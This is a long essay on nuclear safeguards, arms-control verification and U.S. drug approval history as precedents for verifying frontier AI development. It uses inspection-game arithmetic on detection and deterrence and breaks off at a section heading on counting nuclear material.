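# Nuclear safeguards, arms control and drug regulation as precedents for verifying AI development

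## What verification is for when cheating pays

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a rule. Governments have built several large systems for it since the early twentieth century. Drug regulators review a company's test results before letting it sell a medicine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to civil nuclear plants to check that nobody is using the material there to make bombs, and the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles under a series of treaties. Since 2023, researchers, officials and some company heads have proposed comparable systems for the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Whether the older systems are good models for AI depends on how they worked in practice, who cheated and what happened as a result.

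Verification faces much the same problem in each field. A state or company promises restraint but would gain if it alone broke the promise, and it controls most of the evidence of a breach: the buildings, the records and the people who know. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, treat this as a game between an inspector who lacks the resources to look everywhere and an operator who plans a violation to avoid detection. They distinguish it from ordinary quality control, where faults occur at random and nobody is working against the inspector.

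Avenhaus (2004) argues in *Applications of Inspection Games* that to show compliance is a party's best choice under an inspection scheme, one has to work out what the party would get by cheating. Officials and political scientists have often disliked this approach because it treats a government that has ratified a treaty as a possible cheat. Verification also matters to parties that would rather comply. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that when verification is weak, a state has more reason to break the agreement before its rival does.

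### Four tasks

To deter cheating, a regime must check declarations, find what a party did not declare, detect breaches in time, and respond to them. Responding is enforcement rather than verification, but the other three tasks achieve little without it.

A declaration is a party's formal account of what it holds or does. Under nuclear safeguards, as Baker describes them, states report the amount and location of all their nuclear material. Inspectors then measure the material on site, verify the plant's layout and keep parts of the plant under surveillance. The work can be laborious, but inspectors know where to go and what they should find there.

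Finding undeclared activity is harder because inspectors have no declaration to check. The IAEA's 2022 glossary of safeguards (its term for the checks it makes on nuclear material and plants) separates the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. A declaration can describe ten plants correctly and leave out an eleventh. In 2024, 137 states had in force both the standard inspection agreement and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 of these states. For another 61, it drew that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether there was anything else. These unfinished assessments don't imply wrongdoing, but they show how much longer it takes to check completeness. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* reports similar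 figures for 2025, with 75 states in the first group and 63 in the second. Baker adds that the agency relies on tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared activity, and that an earlier version of its system, designed around declared plants, repeatedly missed secret ones.

Detection also has to come early enough for others to act. The IAEA's glossary describes safeguards as deterring states "through the risk of early detection", and what counts as early depends on how fast a cheating state can get what it wants. Avenhaus gives a model in which the gain from a breach grows steadily until somebody discovers it. Suppose a secret programme would bring a state 10 units over a full year, and discovery would bring a penalty of 4 units whenever it came. A thorough inspection every December would catch a programme that began in January but would not deter it, because the state would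 still come out 6 units ahead. Extra inspections that were sure to expose the programme within four months would leave the state with a small net loss. Other breaches have a single deadline, such as the day a bomb is ready, and discovery even a day later is worth very little.

The classic argument about responding to violations comes from the American strategist Fred Iklé. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) held that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects his gains to outweigh the consequences. He developed the point the next year in a *Foreign Affairs* article, which Roberts (2001) retraces in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé distinguished military responses that merely restore the situation from before the agreement from responses that go further and punish. He thought restoration deters poorly because the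 violator either gains or ends up no worse off than before. Punishment is harder on the injured side, which has to accept higher military spending and a sharper arms race. Iklé also expected that an injured government would often decide it had more important business with the violator.

Roberts adds that a breach may threaten only a few of a treaty's members, a difficulty that grew as treaties took in more states. He observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq.

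### How likely detection has to be

A short calculation connects detection with response. Suppose that a breach brings a party a gain of G if nobody detects it and a loss of L if somebody does, and that compliance brings zero. If the chance of detection is p, the breach is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L

which is above zero only while p is smaller than G/(G + L). Avenhaus derives the same condition, in other symbols, for a state under an arms-control treaty.

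If G = 10 and detection brings a loss of 90, the threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. Inspectors who would catch one breach in eight are then good enough, because the party expects to lose 2.5 by cheating. If detection brings a loss of only 10, the threshold rises to 10/(10 + 10), or 50%, and the same inspectors leave the party with an expected profit of 7.5. With a loss of 1, the threshold is 91%. When penalties are weak, deterrence therefore requires near-certain detection, which inspectors who see only part of a party's activity can seldom provide. Iklé's restorative response is roughly the case where L = 0. The threshold is then 100%, and no inspection system can make cheating worse than complying.

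A detected violator may also go unpunished. If it then keeps its gain, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response must exceed G/(G + L) to deter cheating. With G at 10 and L at 90, if detected violations draw a response half the time, the chance of detection must exceed 20% instead of 10%. If they draw a response one time in ten, even certain detection only makes the violator break even.

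Ticket inspection on public transport follows the same logic, and Avenhaus works through the example of Munich. The share of passengers to check is the fare divided by the fine. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors were bringing in about half of what they cost. Fines are a doubtful measure of the inspectors' worth, because if they checked every passenger, everyone would pay the fare and there would be no fines to collect. Likewise, a treaty regime that catches few cheats may be deterring them or missing them, and the number caught does not show which.

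The inequality doesn't yield a usable number for a real government. Nobody can measure what a bomb is worth to a state, and deterrence depends on the state's own estimate of its chances, which may be badly wrong. The IAEA's glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The inequality does imply that better inspection can make up for weak penalties only up to a point, and that a rise in the value of cheating calls for better inspection or stronger penalties.

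### False alarms and missed breaches

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) argues against grading a verification system by its detection rate alone. American intelligence agencies did this in the 1970s, when "high confidence" meant a 90% to 100% chance of detecting a violation. In the paper's extreme case, an inspector who accuses everybody detects every violation and earns the top grade, but the treaty collapses.

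Evidence of a breach is usually a matter of degree. A measurement is slightly off, or a satellite detects a flash that could be a bomb test or something else. Someone has to decide how much evidence justifies an accusation. Lowering that threshold catches more breaches but also accuses more innocent parties, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both missed breaches and false accusations requires better instruments or more access for the inspector.

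How far to trust an alarm also depends on how common cheating is. O'Neill compares two imaginary detectors. The poorer one flags 30% of violators and 20% of innocent parties, and the better one flags 76% and 10%. In his model, parties cheat less when they face the better detector, and the share of violators falls from 53% to about 12%. Of 1,000 parties facing the better detector, about 116 cheat and 884 comply, and it flags 88 from each group. Half of its alarms are therefore correct, compared with 63% for the poorer detector. Officials with the better detector can be less confident in any given alarm, but they are still better off because there is far less cheating.

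False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a party that is falsely accused gains less from complying. Avenhaus adds this loss to the inequality. If a compliant party loses F from a false alarm, and false alarms occur with probability a, the probability of detection has to exceed (G + aF)/(G + L). With G and L both at 10, F at 5 and a at 20%, the threshold rises from 50% to 55%. A more sensitive system therefore detects more cheating, but it also raises more false alarms, which increase the probability of detection that deterrence requires.

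Engineers can measure the error rates of instruments. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that politicians have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Opponents of an agreement can always present the remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it.

### What there would be to check in AI

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. Developers produce the weights through a training run, a computation that repeatedly adjusts them using large amounts of data. The weights are then a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Copying the file leaves no shortfall, as removing plutonium from a store would, so timely detection matters a great deal. Daley remarks that a regime which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

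Compute, the computing power that goes into AI, is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It comes from specialised AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy-duty power and cooling. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, while fifty thousand such chips running at full speed throughout would need 23 days. Runs of that size are therefore hard to carry out without equipment that an outsider could in principle find and count, which is why Baker concentrates on them. But compute is only a loose guide to danger. Daley notes that developers can also add capabilities without a new training run, by applying more computation when a model is in use.

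The list of parties to check would be short. A handful of companies train frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The list would also include cloud providers, operators of large computing clusters, and the states where the machines are located.

A regulator checking a company has the law of its own country behind it. It can demand records, withhold permission to sell and take the company to court, so the penalty for getting caught can be both large and likely. No comparable authority exists over states. Foreign inspectors enter a state with its consent, on terms it has negotiated, and any penalty depends on what other states are willing to do. An agreement on AI might need both kinds of check. Daley imagines a pact under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute. National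 law in each country would require laboratories and data-centre operators to keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint technical body would compare those records with inventories of chips. Inspectors would have to allow for a company deceiving its own government, or a government helping its company deceive the other side.

The gain from cheating might also be much larger. Daley's pact assumes that neither side expects a small lead to last. If one side came to believe that a lead in AI would be permanent and decisive, G would far exceed any available penalty. With G at 1,000 and L still at 90, the chance of detection would have to exceed 92% to deter cheating.

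## Drug approval from 1906 to 1962

The U.S. *Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906* made it a misdemeanour to trade in adulterated or misbranded drugs. Makers had to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients on the label, including heroin and cocaine, but they didn't need permission to sell a product. According to Janssen's *The Story of the Laws Behind the Labels* (1981), many Americans of the time accepted that buyers could and should look out for themselves. On that view, an honest label gave buyers most of the protection they needed. To enforce the law, government chemists, whose bureau later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had to find an offending product on the market and prove their case in court.

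In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act covered false statements about what a drug was or contained, but not false claims about what it cured. Congress extended the law to false claims about cures the next year. According to *Part I* of the FDA's official history, officials then had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, and a seller could escape by showing that he believed in the remedy. The maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold as a treatment for diabetes, was tried and acquitted. Cavers points out in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die as surely as if the weed were poisonous.

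### Evidence of safety before sale

Cavers, a law professor, had helped to draft a stronger bill in 1933. He described the FDA of that time as largely a policing body that acted after the event, and the drafters had instructions to keep that framework. He thought a licensing system would protect consumers far better, but he doubted that Congress would accept one or that the science was ready for it. Even without a licensing system, the bill spent five years in Congress while drug makers, advertisers and apple growers opposed it.

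In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell sulfanilamide, an effective drug against streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance in its laboratory before sending out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. A few animal tests would have revealed the danger, but no law required them.

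The FDA put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, and with help from state and local officials they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They could seize the drug only because it was labeled an elixir, which is supposed to contain alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a solution, Ballentine notes, the FDA would have had no legal authority to recover it. Cavers adds that the bill then before Congress would have given officials a better reason to seize the drug but might not have prevented the deaths, because, like the existing law, it required no check before sale.

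The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The government still had to intervene to stop a sale, because an application otherwise took effect automatically after 60 days, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. Companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, or more than ten a week, according to the FDA's *Part III*. They did not generally have to show that a drug worked. The FDA sometimes asked for such proof when a deadly disease already had an effective treatment, reasoning that a worthless substitute would then be unsafe.

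### Thalidomide and proof of efficacy

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was soon on the market in more than 40 countries. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA, found that the clinical evidence was thin and the data on long-term toxicity were missing. She refused to approve the drug, although the company pressed her and her superiors. By the autumn of 1961 health officials abroad had linked it to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children.

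Merrell never won approval to sell thalidomide in the United States, but the FDA found 17 American cases. Without the agency's knowledge, the company had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients, some of them pregnant. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, in the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, calls this an unregulated clinical trial. The 1938 law controlled sales, so a company could give a drug to thousands of people before selling it. The FDA was examining the application while patients were being exposed elsewhere, a gap like the one that undeclared activity creates in nuclear safeguards.

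Kelsey had blocked thalidomide on safety grounds under the existing law, so the case was a poor argument for requiring proof of efficacy. That requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on the drug industry, which began in 1959 with prices and patents and spread to other complaints. The birth defects drew public attention to his pending bill. Congress dropped the bill's price controls and passed the rest unanimously in October 1962.

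The U.S. *Drug Amendments of 1962* required "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its label claims, defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The government now had 180 days either to approve an application or to offer the company a hearing. If officials did nothing, the drug stayed off the market. They also had to refuse a drug if they had too little information to judge its safety. Doubt about a drug now counted against the company, whereas under the 1912 rule it had protected the seller.

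The new law also required a review of drugs that had entered the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. Thirty panels of outside experts examined about 3,400 formulations between 1966 and 1969 and found only 12% effective for every use their makers claimed. After further data, hearings and lawsuits, the FDA concluded that about a third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of them for years, so clinical experience had been a poor test of whether they worked.

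### The path to approval

The 1962 law let the FDA require animal tests and other laboratory results before a company tried a drug on people. Investigators had to supervise the patients and, with some exceptions, obtain their consent. The company had to record and report the results. These rules closed the gap that had let Merrell distribute thalidomide.

Human testing then proceeds in phases, as *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) describes. Phase I tests for basic toxicity in people without the disease. Phases II and III test safety and efficacy in patients. The regulator sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. Finally, the company compiles the trial results, manufacturing data and proposed label into a very large application, or dossier, and the regulator approves or refuses the drug based on it. The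 company can appeal a refusal to a federal court.

After approval, the company must record and report what happens to patients, and officials may inspect and copy those records. Regulators often require additional trials as well. The FDA can withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case for the drug, if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or if the company refuses access to its records. If the drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the government can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

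Carpenter calls this approval regulation, in which the regulator requires experiments and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell. A fee or a form can also keep a product off the market, but neither generates evidence about it. A company earns nothing from an untested drug until it persuades the regulator to approve it, so it pays for trials it might otherwise have skipped. Before 1938, a company could earn money from a drug while officials looked for a fault in it.

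Most companies also expect to bring the regulator another product. New drugs tend to be more profitable than old ones, partly because of patents, and Carpenter argues that this gives even a successful company strong reasons to behave well in front of the regulator. A company has more to lose if exposure of a falsified trial would also ruin the prospects of its future drugs, so a lower chance of detection is enough to deter it. Deterring a small company with a single drug takes a higher chance of detection, because it has no future drugs to protect.

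AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the FDA is significantly less able to act once a drug is on the market, despite its powers of surveillance and recall. Companies also produce the evidence used to evaluate their own drugs, and some companies and investigators have falsified it.

### One trial or two

Even an honest trial can make an ineffective drug look effective, because some patients recover for reasons unrelated to treatment and, by luck, more of them may be in the group that received the drug. Statisticians therefore limit how often chance alone may produce a success. At the one-sided 2.5% level, a drug with no effect has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a trial. Its chance of passing two independent trials is 1/40 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,600.

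The number of useless drugs that reach patients also depends on how many drugs companies submit. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter final testing, 800 of them do nothing, and a trial passes 90% of the 200 that work. A single trial lets through 20 useless drugs and 180 working ones, so one approved drug in ten is useless. Two trials let through, on average, half a useless drug and 162 working ones, so about one approved drug in 325 is useless. The second trial also keeps 18 working drugs off the market, unless their makers try again. O'Neill described the same trade-off in arms control, between missed breaches and false accusations.

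The calculation fails if the company can choose which trials to show. A company that ran ten trials of a useless drug would have a 22% chance of at least one success and about a 2.5% chance of two or more. If it could hide the failures, requiring two successful trials would protect patients no better than requiring one from a company that ran only one. The FDA therefore needs to know about trials when they start, and it can because companies must get permission to test drugs in humans.

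For decades the FDA usually asked for two pivotal trials, the main trials on which an approval rests. In February 2026 two of its leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that the default would now be one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or data from related drugs. *One and Done*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, notes that this is a change of policy, since the statute has allowed approval on one trial since 1997. Approval on one trial was already common in 2020, when more than half of 49 new medicines reached the market with a single pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. AJMC expects the new default to matter most for common diseases, because cancer and rare-disease drugs often needed only one trial before.

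On trial evidence alone, the chance that a useless drug passes therefore rises from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 40. Prasad and Makary, who give these figures as 6 and 250 in 10,000, reply that biological knowledge now rules out many useless drugs in advance, and that two badly designed trials can both mislead. The second point is sound, since the figure of 1 in 1,600 holds only if the trials do not share a flaw. But confirmatory evidence has no fixed error rate. If it wrongly supported one useless drug in ten, independently of the trial, the combined chance would be 1 in 400. To match two trials, it could wrongly support only one useless drug in 40. The FDA can still demand a second trial, for instance when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measured only a short-term outcome. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior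 officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

### The drug-lag dispute

A regulator that keeps a good drug off the market also harms patients. If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, a two-year delay leads to 10,000 deaths, roughly a hundred times as many as the elixir caused. Those patients are much harder to identify than the victims of a bad drug, so officials face more blame for approving too early than for approving too late. In the 1970s critics argued that the 1962 law had created a "drug lag", in which Americans waited longer than people elsewhere for new medicines.

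In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) estimated what buyers had lost in useful new drugs because of the law and compared it with the money they had saved on useless ones. By his count, companies introduced about 42 new chemical entities (drugs with a newly marketed active substance) a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He concluded that the losses greatly exceeded the savings and that the net effect was like a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in the magazine *Reason*, reported his estimate that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and imposed a net cost of $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death, without reducing the proportion of ineffective drugs.

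Peltzman's method relied partly on what people were willing to pay. An earlier article in Reason predicted that the FDA's defenders would reject consumer sovereignty, the idea that buyers are the right judges of whether a drug works. The review of older drugs supports that objection, since about a third of those introduced under the 1938 law turned out to be ineffective. A patient who recovers cannot easily tell whether the medicine was responsible. Some of the fall in new drugs was therefore what Congress intended.

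This reply explains only part of the decline. If a third of the 42 new substances a year before 1962 were also ineffective, 28 were useful, still well above the 16 a year afterward. Other changes in the industry may account for some of the remaining fall. But Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, also found that regulation had been a major factor in raising the cost and risk of drug development, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies, which could better afford the trials.

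Defenders of the law also point to the trials' results, which gave doctors information about drugs that sales figures could not. According to the FDA, many companies set up rigorous research programmes for the first time after 1962. Peltzman makes a stronger case that requiring so much evidence was costly than that patients could have done without it.

In 1992 Congress addressed the delay at the FDA by letting it charge companies fees to pay for reviewers, and the agency committed to review deadlines. According to the FDA, the argument over drug lag then died down. The AI Now Institute warns that the fees give companies leverage over the agency that judges their products. Faster review also doesn't shorten the years that companies spend on trials before they apply. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a single pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, and cited that expense as one reason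 to stop asking for a second.

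## Nuclear control from 1946 to 1970

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or uranium with a high share of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. Enrichment plants raise that share. Plutonium forms inside reactors that run on uranium, and reprocessing plants separate it from the used fuel. A country that wants electricity from uranium can therefore end up with much of what it would need for bombs, and it would still have that equipment after promising not to make them.

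In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the United Nations set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants for a plan. Their leader was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The other four were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three industrial executives.

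### The case for international ownership

Barnard, Oppenheimer and their fellow consultants started by trying to design an inspection system. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, they concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security while nations ran their own dangerous plants.

Some of their reasons were practical. Guarding against diversion at a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would take an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. Few good engineers would want such dreary work. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they were checking, and could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

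The consultants gave more weight to the political problems. Each inspection would cast public doubt on a nation's good faith, and a nation that suspected its rival of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine or running small research reactors. They could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would first treat so that it couldn't be used in a bomb without difficult further processing. Barnard and colleagues thought a nation that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might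 need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

International ownership would also make a breach easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a breach, whatever its owner intends. Inspectors would not have to find out what each mine's output is for, as they would if nations could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. The simpler rule could therefore reduce both missed breaches and false accusations without better instruments.

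The Authority would still have to find secret mines, so its geologists would survey uranium deposits around the world. If it suspected a site that it had no right to enter, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court and ask for access. The consultants accepted that some risk would remain, but they thought nobody could hide the whole chain of work from mine to bomb.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report offered limited protection against a government that openly seized the international authority's plants on its territory, since a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. It proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others could seize theirs. A seizure would be obvious at once, but other countries would have less time to respond than if the country had started from nothing, which might take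 it several years. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

### Penalties and the order of steps

In a speech on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the financier Baruch kept the international authority but added fixed penalties. He wanted punishment to be as immediate and certain as possible for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing a plant. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a punishment, but Baruch wanted no veto to protect violators of this agreement. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

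Inspection would hardly deter a permanent member of the UN Security Council that could veto any penalty. But even if the veto had been abolished, other countries could not have punished the Soviet Union or the United States without risking war. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Baruch also specified that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its technical knowledge only after a control system was working and penalties were in place. The consultants had left the date for ending bomb production to the American government, but they said that control of raw materials had to come first. The Soviet Union would therefore have to admit foreign geologists while the United States still had its bombs. The consultants also assured American readers that the United States would be in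 a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order on 19 June. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of the time held by the National Library of New Zealand, nations would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violations. Only the United States had stocks, and it would have had to destroy them before international inspectors could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own weapons. At the end of July, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a committee of the commission that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated. Any sanctions would come from the Security Council, where his government had a veto.

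Either plan required one side to give up its main protection before it could be sure the other would comply. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb programme while the Americans stayed armed, and it would have depended on them to agree that the controls were good enough. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the plan a device to preserve the American monopoly.

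The Soviet position on inspection shifted in late 1946. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Molotov that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, though within the Security Council system. On 30 December the UN commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing Baruch's principles, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. OSTI's *international control*, part of an official American history of the bomb, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947, although debate continued into 1948.

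A better order of steps would probably not have saved the talks. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, notes that Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) calls the failure "overdetermined" and says the American administration had itself lost hope in international control by mid-1946. The dispute over timing explains why neither government could accept the other's text, but it is weaker evidence that either would have accepted a compromise. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

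### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

Britain tested a bomb in 1952. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear material give some of it to a new agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. This was more modest than international ownership, and he argued that it could begin without first settling a worldwide system of inspection. A conference in New York adopted the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and the agency came into existence on 29 July 1957, more than three and a half years after the speech.

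Under the Statute, a state that received material, equipment or advice through the agency agreed not to use it for military purposes and to let inspectors check. Two states could also ask the agency to inspect nuclear activities covered by a deal between them, and any state could volunteer its own plants for inspection. A state that made no such request and took no help from the agency did not have to accept inspections. Governments kept the dangerous plants, an arrangement that the consultants of 1946 had thought inspection could not make safe.

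Article II of the Statute requires the IAEA to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve a military purpose. The promised benefits gave countries without nuclear industries a reason to join. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) finds that the treaty organisation for chemical weapons also uses shared benefits in this way. The consultants had also wanted one body to do both jobs, because people who developed the technology would recognise misuse. But their Authority would have run the dangerous plants itself, whereas the IAEA was to help governments acquire reactors and then check on those governments. An agency in that position may be slow to accuse a state it has helped. Successful promotion also increases the number of places that produce plutonium.

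Article XII gives the agency strong rights, but only over the material and plants under safeguards. The agency may examine a plant's design before construction and approve it only if the plant will serve no military purpose and inspectors will be able to do their work. It may demand operating records and reports, and approve how a state reprocesses used fuel. Inspectors have access "at all times" to places, data and people, as needed to account for the material and check compliance. The state may send officials to accompany the inspectors, provided this does not delay them.

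Inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials and suspend the state's rights as a member. According to Wasil and colleagues, today's Board has 35 members, 13 from countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected for two years by the General Conference of all members. No member has a veto on the Board. Stronger measures, such as trade sanctions or military action, require the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members still has the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove.

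### Safeguards plant by plant

The IAEA's supply business stayed small because the main exporters preferred to deal directly with their customers. The United States sold reactors under agreements that gave its own officials the right to inspect, and it began handing inspections over to the agency only in the 1960s. One of the agency's first safeguards cases, in 1959, involved a few tonnes of uranium for a Japanese research reactor.

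The Board approved its first general safeguards rules in 1961, covering reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, which were mostly research reactors. The Board extended the rules to large reactors in 1964 and replaced them with a broader system in 1965. It added procedures for reprocessing plants in 1966 and for plants that make reactor fuel in 1968. By then, eleven years after the agency's founding, it had rules for the main types of civil nuclear plant except enrichment plants. Baker treats this gradual growth as typical, since each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one.

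Even with good rules for each type of plant, inspectors could inspect only the plants and material named in an agreement. A state could admit them to an imported reactor and, without breaking any promise, run a second one that it had built without outside supplies. Canada supplied India with the Cirus reactor under a 1956 agreement that contained a pledge of peaceful use but no IAEA inspections. Israel built its Dimona reactor with French help, also outside IAEA safeguards.

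### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had failed to agree on nuclear controls in 1946, now shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them. They also agreed to IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whether imported or produced at home, so inspection would no longer depend on who had supplied a plant. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The nuclear-weapon states promised not to pass weapons to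 anyone or help other states make them. Under Article VI, all members agreed to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty provided for inspectors to check that states without nuclear weapons kept their promise not to acquire them. It provided no check on whether the nuclear powers were negotiating disarmament in good faith, as Article VI requires, and set no date for disarmament. Any member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state could therefore build up a civil nuclear industry under inspection and then leave, giving other countries very little time to respond.

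The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They could keep their weapons and did not have to accept inspections. Inspections to detect the diversion of nuclear material to bombs would have had little purpose in a country that was allowed to make bombs, and none of the five was prepared to disarm in exchange for a treaty. Waiting for them to do so would have repeated the deadlock of 1946 while more countries built bombs. India objected that the treaty permanently divided states into two classes and required sacrifices from only one. The objection was fair, though it does not show that an equal treaty was possible.

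West Germany and Japan objected to foreign inspections on commercial grounds. Both were building nuclear industries to compete with American and British companies, and they feared that inspectors would interrupt production and take industrial secrets, risks that their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would not face. West Germany and its partners in Euratom, the European atomic energy community, also did not want the IAEA to replace their regional inspection system.

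In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civil plants to IAEA safeguards, so that their companies would bear some of the same burden as companies in states without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards to avoid hampering economic and technological development. Its preamble supports the use of instruments at "certain strategic points", so inspectors could follow the flow of material without access to the whole factory. This protected secrets, but it also focused inspectors on declared plants rather than on finding hidden ones. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975, while Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976.

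France and China did not join the treaty until 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and South Africa, Argentina and Brazil were also outside it in 1970. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Africa all built nuclear weapons. The treaty could not oblige a state that had not joined to accept inspection, and several of the governments most interested in a bomb did not agree to it.

In March 1970, 24 years after the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the treaty's members still had no standard inspection agreement. The IAEA had to write one, including rules for counting all the nuclear material in a country.

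## Counting nuclear material, 1971 to 1990

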